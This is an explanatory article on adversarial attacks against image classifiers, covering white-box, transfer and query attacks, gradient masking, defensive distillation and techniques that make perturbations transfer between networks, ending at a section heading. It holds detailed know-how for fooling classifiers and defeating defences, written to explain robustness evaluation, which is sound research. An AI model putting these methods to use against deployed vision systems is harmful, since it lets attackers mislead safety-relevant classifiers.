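# Why transfer attacks can beat white-box attacks on gradient-masked classifiers

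## What do white-box, black-box and gradient masking mean?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "stop sign" or "7". Researchers test how well a classifier resists these examples by attacking it. In a white-box attack, they use the classifier's own parameters. In a black-box attack, they don't use the parameters, and may instead alter a picture to fool a different network, then try the same picture on the target classifier. White-box attacks should do at least as well because they use more information, but they do worse on some classifiers that have a defence against adversarial examples. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the defence disrupts the gradients that most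 white-box attacks use to decide how to alter an input, but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the classifier.

### The classifier, its loss and the budget

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it becomes a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable weights are its parameters (θ), and outputs one score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the label. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the label changes from one class to another.

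The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the network is. It is small when the network gives image x a high score for its true label y. To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter in θ changes. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and differentiate with respect to x. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one slope per pixel and shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

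The test needs a limit on how much an attacker can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could simply swap it for another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. ε is called the perturbation budget. The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typical budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Too large a budget makes the test meaningless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) points out that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform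 grey.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

### Two ways to follow the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show why such small changes matter using a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker moves the score most by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score then moves by εmn. On 784-pixel MNIST images with ε = 0.25, that is 196 times the average weight, although no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its direction is unrelated to the weights and its effects cancel on average.

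A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks behave in a nearly linear way over short distances, so the input gradient can stand in for w. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM requires one gradient computation and one step. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate to 99.9% on a shallow MNIST classifier and 89.4% on a deeper maxout network. The method is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. For a deep network, it extrapolates the slope at x to the edge of the budget, although the slope may change along the way.

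Projected gradient descent (PGD) assumes much less. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and carries on:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry and his co-authors treat FGSM and PGD as two ways of trying to find the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss. They defended an MNIST network by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. The budget and the attacker's knowledge were the same each time. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true robust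 accuracy, since a better search might have found more errors.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack. The true risk is the average, over images, of the highest loss anywhere within the budget. The measured risk is the average loss at the points the attack found. Obscurity can't be negative, because no attack can find a loss above the maximum, but it can be very large. One denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and 0% when Uesato's team attacked it with a stronger search.

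### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, the classifier under test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), this includes the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers when it classifies, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. Attackers are assumed to know this much because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule cryptographers have followed since 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

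A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and so cannot compute the target's gradient directly. There are three common ways round this.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a separate network, called a surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target. The surrogate can be any classifier for the same task that the attacker can download or train. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that the attacker doesn't need a full training set. For handwritten digits, the procedure starts with as few as ten images of each digit. The attacker gets the target's labels for these images, trains a surrogate on them, shifts the images in the directions that change the surrogate's output fastest, gets labels for the shifted images, and repeats. The attacker then uses the finished surrogate to craft adversarial examples.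 A network hosted by the company MetaMind, which the researchers could access only from outside, misclassified 84.24% of these examples.

Other attackers query the target and need no surrogate. If it returns scores, they can estimate the slope by trying changes to the image. SPSA, which Uesato's group used, nudges every pixel up or down at random, applies the opposite nudge to the original image, compares the two losses and averages over many such pairs. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, names ZOO (zeroth order optimization) as one of the first attacks of this kind. LocalSearch, which *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes, is cruder. It tries changing a few pixels at a time and keeps whichever image has the lowest probability for the correct label.

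If the target returns only a label, small changes to the input usually don't change the output, so the attacker has to work at the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes an image that the target misclassifies and moves it along the boundary towards the original image in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. HopSkipJump also uses random sampling to estimate which way the boundary faces. Neither attack uses the target's gradient, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* gives this as the reason to expect label-only attacks to cope better with gradient masking.

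Papers use these terms differently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, calls query attacks "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for transfer attacks alone, which it notes is not the traditional usage. Ranking the kinds of access is more useful than labeling them, and *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) defines such a ranking formally. One kind of access dominates another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. Someone with the parameters can run the network to get the scores, and someone with the scores can pick the highest to get the label. A white-box attacker can therefore carry out any query attack privately, with the number of queries limited only by computing power.

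### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot's group introduced the term gradient masking for defences that build a model that "does not have useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no sign to use. The classifier still has adversarial examples. The researchers objected that these defences hide the sensitive directions without removing them, and an attacker can find them by other means, such as a surrogate model.

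Gradient masking requires both that adversarial examples exist within the budget and that the gradient fails to lead to them. PGD also fails on an image where the classifier is truly robust, because no adversarial examples exist within the budget, so a failed gradient attack looks the same in either case.

Gradient masking can happen by accident, when a network learns in training to have gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the special case where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable "obfuscated gradients". The cause may be a step with no derivative (shattered gradients), randomness in the defence (stochastic gradients), or a computation so long that gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

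### The paradox, and the part that logic settles

On a classifier without masking, the attacks line up as one would expect. Mądry and his co-authors tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 (out of 255) and took the gradient from three different places:

| Attack | Network that supplies the gradient | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
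| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separate network with the same training | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended copy | 86.0% |

The less the surrogate resembles the target, the less harm the perturbation does. A surrogate trained in the ordinary way, without a defense, is almost useless to the attacker here.

A black-box attack can succeed more often than a white-box attack on the same network. Papernot's team trained a network on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of size 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of inputs when it used the target's own gradient, and on 38.54% when the examples were made on a surrogate and transferred to the target. Athalye and his co-authors discuss a similar case on CIFAR-10 involving thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. A network that combined this defence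 with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% under perturbations made on a different network.

Taken literally, this would mean that an attacker gains by knowing less, which is impossible. Fix the target, the test images and the budget, and write A(a) for the target's accuracy under attack a. Let T be any transfer attack. To run T, one needs the images, their labels and a surrogate. A white-box attacker can have all of these and can ignore the target's parameters for as long as it suits. T is therefore one of the attacks open to the white-box attacker, and the best of those attacks cannot be worse than T:

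true robust accuracy ≤ A(best white-box attack) ≤ A(T)

A white-box attacker can run several attacks on each image, check the results against the target and keep whichever works. If one attack leaves 80% accuracy and another leaves 67%, the two together leave at most 67%, and could leave as little as 47% if they succeed on entirely different images. So if T beats some white-box attack, that attack was not the best one available. In the thermometer case, the designers had full knowledge of the network but used it badly in their attack. Athalye's group ran the real encoding forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

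The inequality holds only if both attacks have the same budget in the same norm. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected published results on undefended ImageNet models, in which one label-only attack succeeds 99.49% of the time and one that uses the model's parameters succeeds 95.56% of the time. These results don't contradict the inequality, because the first attack limits the total size of the perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) and the second limits the change to any one pixel.

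*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes that a white-box attacker may not know the distribution of the training data, while an attacker who trains a surrogate often does. By that definition, each attacker may know something the other doesn't. But white-box knowledge is usually defined more broadly, and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), for example, includes the training data in it. The objection matters if the attacker has stolen a model file, but hardly at all when researchers evaluate a new defence, because they already have the data.

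### The threat model is not the algorithm

People use "white-box attack" to mean either a threat model or an algorithm, which causes much of the confusion. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, while an algorithm is the procedure the attacker runs. PGD is an algorithm that isn't tied to one threat model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum discuss five versions of the PGD attack from Mądry's experiments. Two use the target's parameters and three craft adversarial examples on another network, but all five use the same kind of update step. Conversely, the white-box threat model allows FGSM, PGD, SPSA, every transfer attack and brute-force search.

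Carlini and his co-authors write that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This is correct about the threat model, because a fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can. It is false about any single run of PGD. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says white-box testing is popular because it "enables the strongest attacks", but an evaluator with full access still has to find and run those attacks.

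## Why does a perturbation made on one network fool another?

A transfer attack works when a change to the image that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. Two networks that have learned the same task often respond to the same changes in an image, though this isn't guaranteed. To a first approximation, the angle between their input gradients determines how much of the attack transfers.

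### The first-order account

If an attacker adds a small perturbation δ to an image, the target's loss changes by about δ·g, where g is the target's input gradient. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses this approximation to work out what a transfer attack can achieve. Let ĝ be the surrogate's input gradient. In the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, the step that raises the surrogate's loss fastest has length ε and points along ĝ:

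δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

The target's loss then rises by about

ΔL ≈ δ · g = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(ĝ, g)

‖g‖₂ is the length of the target's gradient, and cos(ĝ, g) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if they are more than 90° apart. A white-box attacker steps along g itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that the transfer attack achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

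Suppose an image has two pixels, the target's gradient is (4, 3), with length 5, and the surrogate's is (12, −5), with length 13. Brightening the first pixel raises both losses, but brightening the second raises the target's loss and lowers the surrogate's. The cosine between the gradients is (4·12 − 3·5) / (5·13) = 33/65, or about 0.51. With ε = 0.1, a white-box step raises the target's loss by 0.5 and a transferred step raises it by about 0.25.

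FGSM moves every pixel by ε, using only the sign of each slope to choose the direction. The surrogate's signs are (+, −), so with ε = 0.1 the target's loss rises by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The target's own signs are (+, +), which would give 0.7. The transferred attack now achieves only a seventh of the white-box increase, because the sign step gives both pixels equal weight, although the surrogate's slope at the second was less than half as steep. The sign step can also help. If the surrogate's gradient were (12, 5), its signs would match the target's and the transferred attack would raise the loss by the full 0.7. In general, a transferred sign step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the target's absolute slopes, counted as positive at pixels where the two networks' signs agree and negative where they disagree.

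Even a small cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's can be useful to an attacker. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/28, or 0.036, with any given gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.2 is more than five times better aligned. If the loss stayed linear far enough out, an attacker following it with five times the perturbation budget could raise the loss as much as one following the target's own gradient with the original budget.

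*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* tests the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The targets and surrogates learned from separate sets of 5,900 images and included linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Pairs with a higher cosine produced more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box error rate. The experiment also compared a simple version of each kind of model with a complex one, which has more freedom to fit its training data. The simple versions had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better, as the factor ‖g‖₂ would suggest.

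The simple versions were also better surrogates on average, even when they had only a fifth of the surrogate training data. The paper explains this by variance, which is how much a surrogate's loss at a given point changes when the same kind of model is trained on a different sample of images. A complex model fits the peculiarities of its sample, so the peaks of its loss move when the sample changes, and an attack may climb a peak that exists in no other model. In the experiment, attacks made on surrogates with higher variance transferred less well.

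The formula assumes that the target's loss is roughly linear over the distance ε, so it fails when a defence has masked the target's gradient. Transfer doesn't require the target to have a gradient. The same experiment included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient, and perturbations from most of the other models fooled them. One tree checked whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

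### Why separately trained networks have similar gradients

The cosine measures how well two networks agree but doesn't explain why. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. That classifier's weights change little when it is trained on a different sample, so the directions that fool it also change little. If the networks are nearly linear, any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient will raise the loss, provided ε is large enough. Adversarial examples should then fill broad regions that different networks can share.

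To test whether linear behaviour causes transfer, Goodfellow's team made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and ran them through two shallow classifiers. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear until it converts scores into probabilities, and the other was an RBF network, whose units respond only to images near a particular point. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. The more linear classifier matched the maxout network more often, as the hypothesis predicts, but the team claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, not that it explains every shared mistake.

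Later evidence on linearity is mixed. Most modern networks are piecewise linear: they divide the space of images into many regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction does, and concluded that this contradicts the linear explanation. The finding rules out the strict version of that explanation, in which both images lie in the same region. But a network's output can still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions if the slope changes little at each crossing, so counting regions doesn't show whether the linear approximation is good enough for an attack.

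An experiment by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, fits the linear account better. They trained MNIST networks with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers and transferred FGSM examples between them. Examples from the network without hidden layers, a linear classifier, fooled the two-layer network 62.9% of the time, compared with 29.2% for examples from the eight-layer network. The result also fits the finding that simple surrogates transfer better, and FGSM has an advantage on a linear model because its single step is exact there.

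In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how broad the shared regions are. The gradient is the best direction for an attack, but a worse one often works. If an attack needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions qualify, because the squares of their cosines cannot add up to more than 1. With α = 0.2, that makes 25 directions. Tramèr's team searched for such directions on one fully connected MNIST network (the surrogate) and tried them on a deeper one (the target). They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. A random perturbation of length 5 from the space that the directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Far fewer directions transferred between two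 convolutional networks, with an average of 2.24 out of the 15.18 found on the surrogate.

The same researchers measured how far an image can move before each network changes its label. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's decision boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the boundary of a second undefended network was 0.32 from the surrogate's. A perturbation that goes slightly further than needed to fool the surrogate will therefore usually cross the target's boundary as well. This is one reason attackers who want an example to transfer use the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of images from other classes, so the networks had learned similar functions overall and didn't just share a few weak spots.

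An attacker can fool a network without a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, by a distance of 4 in the ℓ2 norm. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The perturbation depended only on the data, which suggests that part of the similarity between networks comes from the data.

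### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations transfer mainly because of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change to each image that the budget allows. A useful feature that the attacker can turn against the true label is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. Networks trained on the same kind of images will therefore pick up many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that alters those features will affect all of the networks.

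In the main experiment, Ilyas's team perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though a person would still see only a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new class at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must have carried information about real cats that the new network could use.

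A perturbation might also change the visible shapes slightly towards the new class, so that the network learns partly from robust features. A second version of the experiment controls for this by always turning each class into the same wrong class. If every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats, but the network still scored 43.7%.

Five architectures were trained on images perturbed with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Those that scored higher on the ordinary test set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same features, but a correlation across five architectures is fairly weak evidence.

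### What would separate the explanations

These explanations mostly overlap. In all of them, a perturbation transfers because networks trained for the same task learn similar functions. The cosine measures this similarity, near-linearity explains why it persists across the whole perturbation budget, and shared features explain where it comes from. Distinguishing the explanations requires cases where their predictions differ.

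Adversarial examples may not transfer between two classifiers that use different features, even if both are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, so that the two had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and get the label from the sign of the product. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model still had adversarial examples, but they didn't fool the other model. Tramèr and colleagues used artificial data, though, and they left open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

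Transfer between two networks can also be lopsided. In the ImageNet tests by Wu and colleagues, an iterative attack made on a DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while the same attack in the other direction succeeded 15.9% of the time. Wu's team argue that similar decision boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because similarity is symmetric. The cosine is symmetric too, but the first-order formula multiplies it by the length of the target's gradient, which differs from one target to the next. A bumpy loss surface also reduces transfer only when the network is the surrogate.

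If transfer comes from shared features, perturbations that fool only one network should contain no features that another network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed such perturbations and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. This supports the feature account of transfer, but shows that some adversarial examples have another cause.

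Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these examples "adversarial bugs" and try to measure how common they are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights. For each image, they measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, then divided that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the copies' output changed about as much as it would for a real change of class, and a result near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network. With PGD on CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs when the perturbation budget was small. Above a certain budget, most successful examples altered features that the networks share.

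The measure is partly circular as a test of transfer, because it identifies shared features by checking whether the perturbation affects other networks. The researchers therefore looked for a difference that doesn't depend on other networks. They randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The two kinds do behave differently, although Crawford and colleagues think they lie on a continuum. The networks all had the same architecture, so the experiment is weaker evidence about transfer between different designs.

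### Overfitting to the surrogate

PGD's repeated steps make it stronger than FGSM in a white-box attack, but they can also make the perturbation transfer worse. The steps follow bends in the surrogate's loss surface, some of which exist only in the surrogate, so PGD uses part of its perturbation budget on changes that don't affect the target. This is called overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data and does badly on new data. FGSM takes only one step, so its perturbation is less specific to one network.

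How often this happens is less clear. Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat worse than single-step ones, but Wu and colleagues found the reverse for most pairs of ImageNet networks. These are the success rates for some of their pairs, with a budget of 15 (out of 255) and five steps for the iterative attack:

| Surrogate | Target | FGSM | Iterative attack |
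|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | VGG-16 | 58.8% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-18 | VGG-13 | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |

The iterative attack gains most when the two networks have similar designs, presumably because they share many bends. It does worse than FGSM when a VGG network is the surrogate for a different family. The number of steps also matters, and an attacker without access to the target can't tell when to stop.

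Several methods are meant to keep the extra strength of an iterative attack without its overfitting. They all average gradients, so that the parts specific to one point or one network tend to cancel.

Momentum averages over the steps of the attack. The attacker keeps a running total m of past gradients and follows its sign:

mᵗ⁺¹ = μ · mᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(mᵗ⁺¹))

The constant μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. If a pixel's slope keeps changing sign between steps, its contributions cancel, while a steady slope builds up. Dong and colleagues used this method to win both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. Momentum doesn't remove overfitting altogether. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer rates within 10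 steps and that further steps could lower those rates.

Gradient smoothing averages the surrogate's gradient over nearby images. Wu's team add random noise to several copies of the image, compute the gradient for each, and step along the average. This flattens small bumps in the loss surface that they found hinder transfer. A related method blurs the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which roughly amounts to averaging the gradients of slightly shifted copies of the image.

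Input diversity resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient computation. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, much as random cropping during training forces a classifier to recognise an object wherever it appears. Zhao and colleagues compared five methods of this kind, giving each the same number of altered copies per step. Input diversity, the oldest of the five, transferred best in every case. Earlier papers had reported gains for newer methods partly because those methods used more copies.

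In an ensemble attack, the attacker combines the outputs of several surrogate networks and maximizes the loss of the combination. To see why this helps, suppose that each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a private part that is twice as long and perpendicular to both the shared part and the other private parts. A single surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the shared direction. If the attacker averages four such gradients, the shared part keeps its length, but the average of the private parts is only half as long as each one, so the cosine rises to 0.71.

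Attackers can also train a surrogate so that its adversarial examples transfer better. In *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2023) attack the surrogate during training, test the resulting examples on several ordinary networks, and adjust the surrogate's weights so that the examples fool those networks more often. This requires differentiating through the attack, but the sign function in PGD has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They therefore add smooth functions of the gradient to the update during training, and switch back to ordinary PGD for the final attack.

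These gains come with more visible changes to the image, even when the ℓ∞ limit stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 transfer attacks under the same limit and found that all of them changed the images more visibly than plain PGD, according to several measures of how people perceive images.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less

The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that targeted examples transfer much less often than untargeted ones on ImageNet-scale models. Liu and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack to address this.

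An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the target gives the correct label, and many directions lead out of it. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one chosen class out of perhaps 1,000. The same changes must raise that class's score on both the surrogate and the target, and on the target it must become the highest score. An example that overshoots or veers slightly off course still succeeds in an untargeted attack but may land in the wrong class in a targeted one.

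This is consistent with Goodfellow's finding that two classifiers usually agree on the wrong digit. His attack could push each digit towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, and the classifiers largely agreed on which one that was. Such agreement is easier than agreement on how to reach a distant class.

The choice of loss also affects how well a perturbation transfers. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, shrinks towards zero once the surrogate is nearly certain of the attacker's chosen class, so the attack slows down even though a stronger perturbation would transfer better. The logit loss avoids this by raising the raw score of that class without limit. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared the two losses on an undefended ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 16/255. The targeted success rate against an Xception network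 was 10.4% with cross-entropy and 45.9% with the logit loss.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer and his co-authors got a larger improvement by changing the surrogate. They used ResNet-50 networks that had undergone adversarial training with different ℓ2 budgets, from zero (an undefended network) upwards. A "slightly robust" network is one where this training budget was small. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images for 300 steps on each surrogate, combining momentum, input diversity and a blurred gradient. These are the targeted success rates with the logit loss:

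| Target | Undefended surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks like the surrogate. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP was also trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels. Perturbations from an undefended surrogate hardly affected the transformers, so the large gains from a slightly robust one suggest that slight robustness exposes features that very different networks share.

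Springer and colleagues build their explanation on the feature account. An undefended surrogate relies on many fragile features, some of them peculiar to it. An attack on this surrogate alters whichever features are easiest to change, even if few other networks use them. A little adversarial training makes the surrogate less dependent on its most fragile features, so the attack has to alter features that more networks share. With too much training, the surrogate ignores many of the non-robust features that an undefended target still uses, so the attack doesn't alter those features and succeeds less often. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), linked robust features to non-robust ones and used the link to make targeted attacks that transfer.

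Adversarial training also tends to smooth a network's loss surface, and a smoother surrogate should transfer better for the reasons Wu's team gave. Smoothness could therefore explain why the success rates rise at first, but not, on its own, why they fall again for the convolutional targets. That fall is easier to explain if the surrogate and the target no longer use the same features. More robust surrogates did substantially better when the target was adversarially trained, which also fits the idea that transfer depends on a match between the two networks.

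## How does gradient masking defeat an attacker with full access?

A white-box attacker can compute the target's gradient exactly, but the gradient only describes how the loss responds to infinitely small changes in the image, and the attacker needs to know how it responds to changes as large as ε. If the model's output is flat around the image, changes in jumps, differs each time or comes from thousands of successive operations, the gradient can be zero, random or infinite even when the decision boundary is within ε of the image.

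### Saturation in defensive distillation

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the class scores, called logits, into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_N, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a lower one pushes the largest towards 1.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, which changes the temperature between training and use. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when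 using it. The paper argued that this method makes the network smoother, because a higher temperature shrinks every slope of the output if the logits stay the same.

To give confident answers at temperature 100, the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Once the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits are no longer divided by 100.

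With two classes, the probabilities at temperature T depend only on the gap between the logits, d = z₁ − z₂, and p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). A confidence of 0.9 needs d/T = ln 9, or about 2.2, so at temperature 100 the gap is about 220. At temperature 1, the same gap makes p₂, the probability of the other class, about exp(−220), or 10⁻⁹⁵. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds p₂ to zero and p₁ to exactly 1.

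For an image of class 1, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p₁, and its gradient at temperature 1 is

∇ₓL = p₂ · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

The second factor is the direction the attacker wants, the one that closes the gap, but the computer multiplies it by zero. FGSM then adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, so it returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point.

FGSM fails because the gradient rounds to zero. It needs only the gradient's signs, so a tiny nonzero gradient wouldn't stop it. At a confidence of 0.9, the rounding happens at any temperature above about 47. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, found that FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at temperature 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

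Changing the temperature after training can't make the network more robust. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves the largest one largest, so every image keeps its label. The distilled network therefore has the same adversarial examples at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, but an attacker can follow the gradient to them only at the higher temperature.

### Attacking the logits instead

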